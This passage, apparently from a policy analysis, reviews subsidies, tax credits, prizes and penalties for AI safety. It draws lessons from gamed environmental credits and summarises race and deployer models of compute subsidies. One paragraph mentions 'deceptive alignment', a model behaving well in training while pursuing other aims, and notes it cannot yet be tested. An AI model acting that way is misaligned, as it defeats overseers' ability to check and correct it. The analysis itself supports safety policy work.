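That is enough to get any developer's attention. It also creates a strong incentive to game the certificate, and no incentive to make a system safer than the certificate requires. Once every major developer was certified, the credit would no longer favour safer suppliers, and the government would be paying a tenth of everyone's AI bills. This could increase total harm by encouraging more use, even if each system was somewhat safer. The credit would also not reward developers for making free services or systems they use only internally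 safer.

This proposal is modelled on the US tax credits for energy-efficient products. Arbel says that Korean appliance makers, Japanese carmakers and Chinese solar panel producers redesigned their products to qualify, so an AI credit could influence foreign developers too. He gives no figures for how much of that redesign was due to the credits. Tying a reward to a certificate is feasible, since a US rebate programme for efficient electric homes requires products certified by ENERGY STAR, the government's energy-efficiency label. But Tech Brew's *Rising energy costs could be a ‘surprising positive’ for energy-efficient home appliances* (2025) reports that the 2025 tax law is phasing out the main home efficiency credits. A developer might not start a five-year safety project if Congress could withdraw the reward after two years.

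AI is also harder to certify than a refrigerator. Arbel's certificate would cover a model's resistance to attacks and misuse, the interpretability of its reasoning, and its resistance to "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. There is no accepted test for deception, so officials would have to leave it out or certify something they could not measure.

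### Government contracts and medals

A government can also favour safer developers when it buys AI for its own use. Arbel points to Operation Warp Speed, in which the US government used its purchasing power to speed up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. Suppose a developer would make a $100 million profit on a contract, and a good safety record raises its chance of winning from 30% to 40%. That increase is worth $10 million in expected profit. Unlike a prize, a contract can require continued testing for as long as the agency uses the system.

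However, an agency buys for its own needs. It may care more about keeping its files secret than about preventing harm to others, and may even want a model with fewer restrictions. The simpler compliance procedures in Arbel's safety charter could also reduce government scrutiny of a company just after it qualifies.

Awards cost much less. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. He also proposes a public leaderboard showing who solved recognised safety problems first. He cites the Baldrige Award, a US prize for quality management that carries no cash. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that runs it, commissioned a study that estimated the award's benefits at about 820 times its costs. Arbel also cites a workplace safety programme whose members display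 a flag and have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. But employers with good safety records are the most likely to join, so the lower rate does not show how much the programme improved safety.

Arbel argues that prestige is harder to game than a tax credit, because a developer cannot consistently fake the technical achievement needed to top a public leaderboard. Chatbot Arena is a clear counterexample, since developers improved their rank there by choosing their best results. A company can also gain prestige from a promise it later fails to keep, such as OpenAI's Superalignment pledge.

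His argument is stronger when applied to the respect of other researchers. If a developer publishes a method for detecting deception, other teams can try it, and a method that doesn't work will not impress them for long. A medal awarded several years after publication would reward methods that had survived such checks. An annual medal for the leading company would depend more on publicity. If it were limited to three winners, developers would also have the same reason to withhold help from rivals as they would with a single cash prize.

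### Laboratory tests for refined coal

Between 2010 and 2021, the US government gave companies a large tax credit, about $7 per ton, for "refined" coal, which they had treated with chemicals to reduce pollution when power plants burned it. To qualify, the coal had to produce 20% less nitrogen oxides and 40% less of either sulphur dioxide or mercury. The measured reductions mostly failed to appear in practice.

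The credit dates from 2004. At first, companies also had to show that refining raised the coal's market value by at least 50%, and hardly anyone claimed it. Congress dropped that condition in 2008, and by 2017 refined coal made up about a fifth of the coal used for US electricity. The tax service let companies prove the reductions with measurements from power plants or with laboratory tests, and most apparently chose laboratory tests. According to Inquirer's *US Congress launches probe into multibillion-dollar clean coal tax credit*, a company could qualify by testing relatively small amounts of coal once a year.

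Prest and Krupnick (2019), in *How Clean is “Refined Coal”?*, compared pollution per unit of fuel from refined and ordinary coal at power plants. The average boiler in their data had a capacity of about 500 megawatts, while one major laboratory used a boiler of less than 1 megawatt. Their monthly records from 2016 to 2018 covered 639 boilers, which burned more than 90% of the coal in the US power sector. They took account of each boiler's pollution controls, and repeated the comparison for 78 boilers that had burned both kinds of coal to rule out the effect of permanent differences between boilers. The table shows the results for boilers with pollution controls.

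| Pollutant | Required reduction | Measured reduction, all boilers | Measured reduction, boilers that burned both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 20% | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| Sulphur dioxide | 40% (or mercury) | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Mercury | 40% (or sulphur dioxide) | 24.1% | 28.2% |

The reductions in sulphur dioxide were too small to distinguish from zero. Prest and Krupnick also analysed individual boilers where they had enough data, and found none that met the full requirements. At one plant, mercury emissions per unit of fuel rose by nearly 60% after the switch to refined coal. Prest and Krupnick accept that their evidence might not be enough to legally deny a company the credit, since the rules allowed laboratory tests.

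They estimated that the programme produced $457 million of health benefits in 2017, at a cost to society of about $900 million. If the plants had met the targets for nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide, the benefits would have exceeded $3.6 billion. The final version, *How Clean is “Refined Coal”?* (2020), puts the costs at more than seven times the benefits. By then, Prest and Krupnick had also modelled the electricity grid and found that the credit kept some coal plants open longer, according to Resources for the Future's *New Report Releases Findings About the $1 Billion-Per-Year Refined Coal Tax Credit*. The harm from those plants' extra carbon dioxide far exceeded the small health benefits.

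Companies claimed nearly $9 billion through the credit from 2010 on, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. GAO found that none of the four federal agencies involved had reviewed whether the credit achieved its purpose. The credit expired at the end of 2021.

An AI analogy would be a buyers' credit for every use of a model that had passed a yearly laboratory test. The test might consist of short conversations with the model in its standard settings, while customers might connect the model to their email and files and let it work alone for hours. The developer would collect the full reward even if the safeguards were only half as effective in that use, and the credit would encourage more of it, though it was never tested. A government could reduce the problem by testing models in the conditions in which customers use them, and by not letting developers choose an easier test instead.

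### Making more gas in order to destroy it

Companies can also game a payment for improvement by making the starting point worse. Under Joint Implementation, a scheme set up by the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, projects could earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. Some projects earned credits by destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant, and each tonne of it counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At €10 a credit, destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned €117,000, much more than it cost.

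*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) describes three projects at two Russian chemical sites that earned credits for destroying the waste gases HFC-23 and SF6. Two of the projects at first calculated their credits under rules with safeguards against producing extra waste, but in June 2011 they switched to a calculation without those safeguards. Waste of both gases had risen abruptly from the second quarter of that year, to levels well above anything the plants had recorded or predicted. The third project never had such safeguards, and its waste also rose above past levels.

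Most of the increase in waste came from more waste per tonne of product rather than from higher refrigerant production. At one plant, waste SF6 rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9% once the plant could earn credits, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Kollmuss and colleagues report an estimate that the projects received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66% to 79% of those issued for periods without safeguards. The auditor did not address the incentive to make more gas, and missed reports in which a plant claimed to have destroyed more gas than it had produced.

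Similar projects in developing countries show the same pattern. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits. Still, Kollmuss and colleagues think the Russian plants would probably not have captured the gas without the payments. Because the plants controlled the baseline, the government could pay for work that would not otherwise have been done and still pay several times too much for it.

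A similar risk arises in AI if a government pays a developer for the difference between a model's safety before and after safety training. Suppose a developer's models normally comply with 10% of dangerous requests before that training and 5% afterwards. At €1 million per percentage point, the developer would earn €5 million. If it skipped its usual filtering of dangerous material in the earlier stages of training, the model might comply with 40% of dangerous requests before safety training. The developer could then add the filtering back, reach the same 5% and collect €35 million for a model no safer than its usual ones.

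A milestone fixed in advance, like those in the ZEW proposal, avoids this problem because it pays for the final level of safety, whatever the starting point. The refined coal problem would remain if the model reached that level only in the test.

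## Subsidising some developers in a race and not others

A subsidy can make one developer safer and still increase the total risk if its rivals cut back on safety to keep up. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race between developers to find out when this happens. The subsidy in the model lowers the price of computing power, which a government could do by paying part of the cost of renting chips.

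### How the race works

Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. If it uses an amount *Xp* for performance and *Xs* for safety, its performance *p* and safety *s* are

*p* = *B* × *Xp*^*β*

*s* = *A* × *Xs*^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*).

*B* and *A* describe how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and *β* and *α* describe how quickly the results grow with compute. The safety-performance tradeoff, *θ*, is the degree to which higher performance makes a given level of safety harder to reach. If *θ* is 1.5, a 1% rise in performance lowers safety by about 1.5% unless the developer does more safety work. If *θ* is negative, better-performing systems are easier to make safe.

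A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a developer with a performance of 60 has a 60% chance against a rival with 40. A developer's safety is its odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90% chance. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, so if two developers each have a 90% chance of avoiding one, the chance that neither causes one is 81%. In another version, only the winner can cause a disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner receives a prize worth 1. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses *d*.

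### Cheaper compute for everyone

Suppose a subsidy leads a developer to use *c* times as much compute for both purposes. Its performance rises by a factor of *c*^*β*, which makes safety harder, so its safety changes by a factor of

*c*^*α* × *c*^(−*θβ*) = *c*^(*α* − *θβ*).

If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, quadrupling compute doubles the results. When a developer doubles its compute for both safety and performance, its safety rises by 19% if *θ* is 0.5 and falls by 16% if *θ* is 1.5. If two developers that together had an 81% chance of avoiding a disaster both did this, their chance would become about 84% in the first case and 78% in the second. When *θ* is 1.5, a developer that doubled its performance compute would need 2.8 times as much safety compute to keep its safety constant.

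Developers can also respond to a lower price by changing how they divide their compute. When Jensen and colleagues allowed for this, they found the same condition: among identical developers, a higher compute price improves safety if and only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. (One sentence in their introduction reverses the condition, but their formula and numerical example match the version given here.) A general compute subsidy can therefore improve or reduce safety, depending on numbers that nobody has measured well.

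They mention one encouraging result, that the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved at similar rates as the models grew. Ren and colleagues found mixed correlations between capability and safety scores, which suggests that the tradeoff varies with the kind of safety but does not give a value for *θ*.

### A small lead and a large one

A subsidy for one developer also changes how hard the others compete. In the model, a 1% rise in performance raises a developer's chance of winning by *q*(1 − *q*) percentage points, where *q* is its present chance. A disaster would cost it *q* + *d*, because it would lose its chance at the prize and bear the disaster cost as well. Dividing the gain by the loss gives

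*q*(1 − *q*)/(*q* + *d*),

which measures how strongly the race pulls the developer towards performance. In the version where any developer can cause a disaster, a stronger pull means that a developer with a given level of safety uses a smaller share of its compute for safety. The table shows the pull when *d* is 0.2, a fifth of the prize.

| Chance of winning | Gain from 1% more performance (percentage points) | Loss from a disaster | Pull towards performance |
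|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.19 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Suppose two developers are equally likely to win the race, and a subsidy raises one's chance to 60%. The subsidised developer's incentive to favour performance over safety falls from 0.36 to 0.30, but its rival's rises to 0.40, because the rival still gains almost as much from better performance and has less to lose in a disaster. The subsidised developer also has more compute, which makes its system less safe if *θ* is high. Total safety can therefore fall.

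If a much larger subsidy raises the developer's chance of winning to 99%, neither side gains much from better performance. The leader can concentrate on safety, and the rival mostly wants to avoid a disaster. Jensen and colleagues find that a government can make a safe outcome as likely as it wants by giving a single developer cheap enough compute, as long as *d* is greater than zero. If *d* were zero, a rival with almost no chance of winning would lose almost nothing in a disaster. The result also depends on the prize being fixed. A leader that benefited from higher performance beyond its effect on winning, for example because customers paid more for it, would keep pursuing it even without a serious competitor.

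A subsidy of that size would be very expensive. With *β* at 0.5 and equally productive developers, a 60% chance of winning requires 2.25 times the rival's performance compute, and a 90% chance requires 81 times. The rival would probably buy less compute once it fell far behind, which would make such a lead cheaper. Even so, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary by the same researchers, calls the finding "not particularly helpful" to a government that cannot afford an enormous subsidy. It adds that safety can be especially bad when one developer has only a small advantage.

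Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. In each round, a participant could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe move also earned the participant more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback at the end. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind tended to choose it more often than those who were ahead.

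The effect of being ahead or behind, however, was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed: participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

### Which developer to help

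A government with a modest budget cannot give any developer a decisive lead, so it has to choose which ones to help. Jensen and colleagues compare pairs of developers that differ in only one respect. The table shows which developer in each pair is safer to subsidise.

| Difference between the developers | If any developer can cause a disaster | If only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
| One gets more performance from the same compute | The less productive one if *θ* is low, the more productive one if *θ* is high | The more productive one if *θ* is above −1 |
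| One believes safety is much harder to achieve | No general rule | The one that believes safety is harder |
| One would suffer more from a disaster | The one that would suffer less if *θ* is low; otherwise it depends on the other parameters | Much the same, with an exception for some values near *θ* = 0 |

When the tradeoff is weak, both developers are willing to spend on safety, but subsidising the more productive one widens the gap between them and pushes the other to cut corners. When the tradeoff is strong, both are reluctant to spend on safety, and subsidising the less productive one makes the competition closer. It is then better to subsidise the more productive developer, which can use some of its advantage for safety.

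These results mostly compare subsidising one developer with subsidising the other, so subsidising even the better recipient may be worse than subsidising neither. In one example, one developer was twice as productive as the other, and the subsidy halved the recipient's compute price. The safest policy was to subsidise nobody under a very strong tradeoff, and to subsidise only the more productive developer under a moderately strong one.

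Differences in belief matter because a developer that overestimates *A* expects a little safety work to achieve a lot. If it thinks safety is almost free, it will use most of any subsidy for performance, so the government should subsidise its more worried rival instead. But this is reliable only when the developers' beliefs differ greatly and only the winner can cause a disaster. If one developer is only somewhat more worried than the other, subsidising the less worried one can be safer.

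Subsidising the careless developer in a race can be safer than subsidising the careful one, because the two react differently to falling behind. Suppose the careful developer has a 92% chance of avoiding a disaster and the careless one 88%, so the chance that both avoid one is 81%. A subsidy might raise the careful developer's chance to 93%, while the careless one, now further behind, cuts corners until its chance drops to 85%. The combined chance would then fall to 79%. If the government subsidised the careless developer instead, its chance might rise to 90% because it no longer had to cut corners. The careful one might slip only to 91%, since it is unwilling to give up much safety to catch up, and the combined chance would be 82%. These percentages are invented, but Jensen and colleagues find this pattern in many cases when the careful developer is the one that would suffer more from a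 disaster.

This does not mean that governments should pay careless companies. When the researchers made safety work ten times as productive and performance work half as productive in one example, subsidising the careful developer became the better choice under a strong tradeoff. All developers in the model also want to win, and they value safety only because a disaster would hurt them. A developer that cared only about safety would not face the same pressure.

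### What the model leaves out

The researchers tested the four claims about compute prices, large subsidies, productivity and beliefs numerically rather than proving them, because the equations have no convenient general solution. They calculated each developer's best choices for many combinations of parameters and accepted a claim if it held in every case. They tried to cover the most plausible combinations, but an untested one could still contradict a claim.

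Most of the analysis covers two developers who choose once and at the same time. Neither can enter or leave the race, so the model cannot show a rival dropping out, which a very large subsidy might cause. The model also leaves out shared safety research. A subsidy that is harmful in the model could be useful if the subsidised developer published a method that made its rivals safer.

Each developer in the model also knows how productive its rivals are and what they believe. Real companies have to guess, and Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) shows that poor information about rivals can keep a race going. In their model, two firms would each stop developing a dangerous technology if the other did. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both always stop at some point, provided the risk eventually outweighs the profit from continuing. If news of a stop travels slowly enough,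 both may race until a disaster occurs, because neither expects the other to notice its restraint and copy it in time.

Few formal models could help a government choose which developers to subsidise. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), for example, analyses subsidies but leaves differences between firms to future research.

### Paying only for safety, or only above a threshold

In *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager have since compared three interventions that put conditions on the developer. A government could subsidise only safety research, subsidise all of a developer's spending if its plans would reach a required level of safety, or penalise developers whose plans would fall short of it. Roughly speaking, all three do better than a compute subsidy that developers can use as they like. The threshold subsidy and the penalty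 can be much better than the safety-only subsidy on both safety and cost. The paper gives no figures for this ranking, but the earlier model suggests some reasons for it.

A safety-only subsidy makes safety work cheaper but doesn't limit performance. If *θ* is high, a developer can do more safety work and still become less safe by increasing performance even faster. A threshold subsidy pays nothing in that case. It also helps with the developer's other costs, which partly compensates a developer that slows down to meet the threshold for falling behind in the race.

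The threshold applies to the level of safety a developer will reach after receiving the subsidy. If a government simply picked the most careful developer, that developer might become less careful once it had the money, or its rivals might take more risks. With a threshold, the developer loses the subsidy if its plans fall short, and its rivals can qualify too. This works only if an auditor can judge the plans and check that the developer follows them.

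Developers might even welcome a penalty for carelessness. Suppose two developers each earn 10 if both are careful and 6 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it earns 12 and the other earns 3. Each does better by being careless whatever the other does, so they end up with 6 each. With a penalty of 4, a careless developer earns 8 against a careful rival, less than the 10 from being careful, and 2 against a careless rival, less than the 3 from being careful. Both developers therefore choose to be careful, earn 10 each and pay no penalty.

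### Rewards and penalties when the risk is unknown

Penalties have a drawback if a government cannot tell how dangerous a technology is. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a population of developers that race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. Safe development costs more and is slower. In one of the main examples, unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, but a developer that chooses it risks losing everything in a setback.

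If that risk is above 78%, developers learn to be safe without any incentive. Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off as a group if everyone were safe, but the unsafe strategy spreads. Below 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk even for the group. Incentives are therefore useful only in the middle range.

The rewards and penalties in this model come from other developers. A safe developer can slow down an unsafe one, for instance by reporting it or refusing to work with it, or speed up a safe one by sharing staff and knowledge. Either action also slows the developer that takes it. Penalties reduced unsafe development in the medium-risk range under a wider set of conditions than rewards did, sometimes even when they slowed the punisher as much as the offender. But very efficient penalties, unlike rewards, also suppressed fast development in the low-risk range, where it made the group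 better off.

Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are safer when the risk is unknown, and that penalties may work better when a government can establish early that the risk is high. The argument for rewards is weaker for AI than it looks, because a setback in their model hurts only the developer that took the risk. If part of the harm falls on the public, fast development can be bad for society at risk levels where it is good for developers. A penalty that appears excessive in the model might then be justified.

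Rewards that developers give each other help against unsafe development only if they speed up the recipient by more than they slow down the giver. Even then, a safe developer that gives no rewards does better than one that does, because it can receive help without giving any. A government could solve this by funding the rewards itself, but it would have to ensure that the money didn't make the race more dangerous.

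### Credits that free money for training

A safety credit can increase risk if a developer uses the money to improve performance. Suppose Matrix spends $1 billion on computing power for performance, in addition to its $40 million of pure safety research and $400 million of product work that also improves safety. If a 25% credit leads it to add $10 million of pure safety research, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 12% in the race model with *α* and *β* at 0.5.

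If only pure safety research qualifies, Matrix has $2.5 million of the credit left after paying for the extra research, too little to affect performance much. Under a definition as wide as ARI's, which also covers the product work, Matrix has $102.5 million left. If it spends all of this on computing power for performance and *θ* is 1.5, the rise in performance cancels most of the benefit of the extra research, and the odds of avoiding a disaster improve by only 4%. If the credit led to no extra safety research and Matrix spent the full $110 million on computing power, the odds would fall by 7.5%.

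These calculations assume that a shortage of money limits Matrix's training. A company that can easily raise money has probably already bought all the chips that seem worth their price, so the credit would mostly go to its shareholders. The credit is more likely to fund extra training at a developer whose investors limit its spending. Many such developers owe little tax, so making the credit refundable to reach them would also increase the risk of paying for their training runs.

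### Racing faster because it is safer

Successful safety research can encourage developers to speed up, just as a driver with better brakes might drive faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to calculate how much of the research's safety benefit would be lost this way. The model covers the period between the first AI system that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose how much of their compute to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three.

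At the starting point, each developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. The period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes these numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and sets the strength of competition so that using 50% for capability research is each developer's best choice.

A developer slows down only if the delay prevents enough danger. In Gan's example, another month's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger over the period, by about 0.083. Most of that threshold comes from the fear of losing the commercial prize. A rule that slowed all developers equally would remove this fear and lower the threshold to 0.0025. Better safety research does not lower the threshold, but it reduces the danger that a delay could prevent, so developers speed up.

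The table shows what happens when each month of safety research produces more knowledge.

| Knowledge from each month of safety research | Catastrophe risk if developers keep their old pace | Share of compute they choose for capability research | Catastrophe risk at the pace they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
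| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% |

Faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain. Gan also considers a rule that requires every developer to raise the safety share of its compute from 5% to 25%. The developers respond by raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common limit on speed, the risk would be 4.1%.

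The model probably exaggerates the response. When developers use 25% of their compute for safety and 75% for capability research, they have none left to serve customers. A real company would then lose its revenue, which the model leaves out. The starting risk is also a deliberately high example. Gan repeats the main comparison with a starting risk of 25%, and reports that below about 12% the model cannot reproduce the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although these do not assume a full-speed race.

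A similar problem arises if a government pays just one developer to slow down. If one of the three developers cuts its research to the level that is best for all three jointly, the others slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If all three made the same cut, the risk would fall to about 6%. Gan applies this reasoning to the accord that Trump and six companies signed in September 2026. The accord's audits could lower the risk, but it sets no limit on speed, so each developer would still gain as much from going faster.

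Not all safety research encourages racing, however. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can advance safely up to a threshold, which rises as safety research progresses. Above the threshold, they risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Suppose their profits grow by 10% a year if both race at full speed, and the threshold rises at a fraction *g* of that speed. If the danger above the threshold is constant, both firms prefer to keep pace with safety research when the yearly risk is at least

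(1 − *g*) × 10%.

If the threshold rises at 20% of full speed, the firms prefer restraint to racing only if the risk above the threshold is at least 8% a year. If it rises at 60% of full speed, a risk of 4% is enough, because the firms give up less profit by waiting. With a risk of 5%, faster safety research would therefore make them switch from racing to restraint. But if safety work cut the risk from 9% to 5% while the threshold still rose at 20% of full speed, they would switch from restraint to racing.

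A credit could thus have opposite effects depending on the work it funded. Research that establishes how to build more capable systems safely would raise the threshold. Emergency measures that make an unsafe system less likely to cause a disaster would make it less risky to exceed the threshold. Many projects would do some of both, so the two kinds of work would be hard to separate in a tax rule. Faster safety research also does not guarantee restraint, because each firm may still race if it expects the other to.

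### Telling the developers apart

To apply these results, a government would need to know which developer is more productive, which is more careful, and how strong the safety-performance tradeoff is. It could not simply ask the developers, because a developer that knew careful companies received cheap chips would claim to be careful.

Safety budgets would not settle the question either. Suppose one developer has a 60% chance of winning and a disaster cost of 0.2, and another has a 40% chance and a disaster cost of 0.4. The pull towards performance is 0.30 for both, so if they are otherwise alike and have reached the same level of safety, they will devote the same share of compute to safety, even though the second fears a disaster twice as much. An official might attribute the leader's caution to good intentions when it comes from being ahead.

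It can even be hard to tell who is leading because, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, companies' internal models may be well ahead of their released ones. They find that a longer delay between building and releasing a model makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. The delay would also mislead a government that ranked developers by their public models. If the government meant to help the leader but chose a company that was actually behind, it would narrow the gap between them, which is the more dangerous choice when the tradeoff is strong.

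A threshold subsidy open to every developer needs less of this information, because companies select themselves by meeting the threshold. But a threshold that is easy for the leader could be out of reach for a smaller developer with equally good intentions, so a scheme with the same rules for everyone could still favour one company.

### Favouritism and concentration

A government that chooses which companies to subsidise also gives them a reason to compete for its favour. Suppose two developers each have a 50% chance of winning a race worth $100 billion to the winner, and a subsidy would raise one developer's chance to 90%. The subsidy would be worth $40 billion on average to that developer and would cost its rival the same amount. Both could justify spending heavily on lobbying, and officials could use the decision to reward political support.

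The risk is greater when officials do not have to explain their choices. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. An administration that chose subsidy recipients in the same way could punish a critic without admitting it. Published criteria would make this harder, but the formal models do not provide a simple rule that officials could publish. Under a rule such as "help the more productive developer if *θ* is high", officials would still have to decide which developer is more productive and whether *θ* is high.

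Some critics, whom Fudenberg and Koh cite, warn that intervention in the AI race could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A subsidy large enough to end serious competition would do this deliberately. The safety argument for such a subsidy is that competition can increase risk. In Gan's starting example, the risk is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Fudenberg and Koh also find in their stopping model that two competing firms always take a dangerous technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

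But a monopolist stops only when the risk to itself outweighs its profit. It can still ignore most of the harm to the public, and it can charge customers more because they have no alternative. The government would also depend on the company it was supposed to supervise, both for AI services and for information about their dangers. If that company proved careless, there might be no competitor to replace it.

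A government also could not guarantee that its chosen developer stayed ahead, because another country might subsidise its own developer. If both subsidies doubled their recipient's compute, neither developer would gain a lead. With *θ* at 1.5 and the same division of compute as before, the two developers in the first example would have a 78% chance of avoiding a disaster, down from 81% without subsidies.

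## Paying model providers or the firms that deploy their models

Many people use AI through products that other companies build on a developer's model. A travel agency, for example, might pay for access to a model, train it further on the agency's data, and offer it to customers as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, either company could have prevented the error. A government that wants fewer such errors can subsidise the developer (the "provider" in this section) or the firms that deploy its model.

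Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models the choice between subsidizing a single model provider and subsidizing several competing firms that deploy its models. In this setting, a subsidy to the wrong side can leave product safety unchanged.

### How deployers top up the provider's work

The provider first decides how much safety data to collect and train on, then negotiates an access fee with each deployer. Each deployer adds its own safety data, and finally the deployers compete for customers. The provider's data help every deployer, but less than data a deployer collects for its own task. Only the deployers face fines or a damaged reputation when accidents happen.

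A deployer keeps adding data until the next unit costs as much as it saves. If the deployer adds *k* units and the provider's work is worth *P* of the same units, this happens when

*β* × *b* × *A*/(*k* + *P*)^(1 + *β*) = *λ*.

Here *λ* is the deployer's cost per unit of safety data, *b* is the cost at stake from accidents, and *A* is the sensitivity of the deployer's profit to its costs. *β* describes how fast data reduce accidents, and is unrelated to the *β* in the race model. Solving for the total, *k* + *P*, gives

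*k_m* = (*β* × *b* × *A*/*λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*)).

The provider's contribution does not appear in this formula, so each deployer has a fixed target and tops up whatever the provider has done. If the target is 100 units, the deployer adds 60 when the provider's work is worth 40, and 30 when it is worth 70. If the provider's work is worth 100 or more, the deployer adds nothing.

### A subsidy for deployers

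A 25% subsidy lowers *λ* by a quarter. If *β* is 1, the data target rises by a factor of (1/0.75)^(1/2), or 15.5%. If *β* is 0.5, it rises by 21%. Avoidable accidents fall by 13% in the first case but only 9% in the second, despite the larger increase in data, because data reduce accidents more slowly when *β* is lower.

The subsidy has no effect if the provider's work already exceeds the deployers' new target. For example, if that work is worth 120 and the subsidy raises the target from 100 to 115.5, the deployers still have no reason to add anything.

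A deployer subsidy can also lead the provider to do less safety work. That work saves deployers the cost of doing their own, so they will pay the provider a higher fee. When the government pays part of the deployers' costs, the provider's work saves them less, so it adds less to the fee.

An invented example illustrates the size of this effect. Ten deployers each have a target of 100. A batch of safety data costs the provider $1,000 but costs a deployer $16,000, because it needs expert staff. The provider's work is worth the square root of the number of batches it collects, so 1,600 of its batches are worth as much as 40 of a deployer's. Each deployer pays a flat fee that gives the provider half of the gain from their deal, and *β* is 1. The table shows how the companies respond if the government announces a subsidy before the provider trains its model.

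| Subsidy | Value of provider's work | Batches each deployer adds | Total safety | Cost to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| 25% to deployers | 30 | 85.5 | 115.5 | $3.4 million |
| 25% to provider | 53.3 | 46.7 | 100 | $0.7 million |
| 60% to provider | 100 | 0 | 100 | $6 million |
| 70% to provider | 110 | 0 | 110 | $8.5 million |

The deployer subsidy leads each deployer to do 42.5% more safety work, but 10 of the 25.5 extra batches only replace work the provider stops doing. An evaluation based on deployers' accounts would therefore greatly overstate the improvement.

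### Subsidising whoever invests last

The 25% subsidy to the provider changes who does the work and who pays for it, but not the total amount of work. The provider does more, and each deployer does less by the same amount. In this example, deployers would keep adding data until the government paid 60% of the provider's costs, and only a subsidy above that level would make the products safer.

While deployers are topping up, total safety equals *k_m*, which depends on the deployers' cost of data, not the provider's. Once the provider exceeds the deployers' target, total safety equals the value of the provider's work, which depends on the provider's cost instead. A government that wants to raise total safety should therefore subsidise whoever makes the last investment. If the provider in the example had already passed the deployers' target without a subsidy, a 25% subsidy to it would raise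 total safety by 10%, and a small subsidy to deployers would have no effect.

The provider is more likely to invest last when it has many customers, because one batch of its data helps them all. In the example, its contribution would grow in proportion to the number of deployers until it reached their target.

### Why the provider may do too little

In the example without subsidies, the provider stops at 1,600 batches. Another batch would cost it $1,000 and save each of the ten deployers about $200, or $2,000 altogether. But the provider would recover only half of that saving through higher fees, so it would gain nothing. The deployers would be better off if they jointly paid for the extra batch, but each negotiates its own fee and none pays for the benefit to the others.

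This wastes $1.6 million. The companies spend $11.2 million on safety data, of which the deployers pay $9.6 million, but the same level of safety would cost $9.6 million in total if the provider collected 6,400 batches. A 50% subsidy would lead the provider to do this, and Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of the subsidy by taxing the companies that benefit. The subsidy could be worthwhile for the savings alone, even though it would not prevent any additional accidents.

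The provider also invests less if deployers pay for each unit of text the model processes than if they pay a flat subscription. This is because a higher per-unit fee makes every sale more expensive for deployers, so they sell less, and the fee costs them more than it brings the provider.

### Why competing deployers may do more than suits their industry

A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the deployer, but for the industry they are mostly a transfer between firms. Deployers can therefore spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

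The size of the difference depends on how easily customers can switch between products, which the model measures from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With ten deployers, a switching value of 0.5 and *β* at 1, each deployer's target is twice the level that would maximise industry profit.

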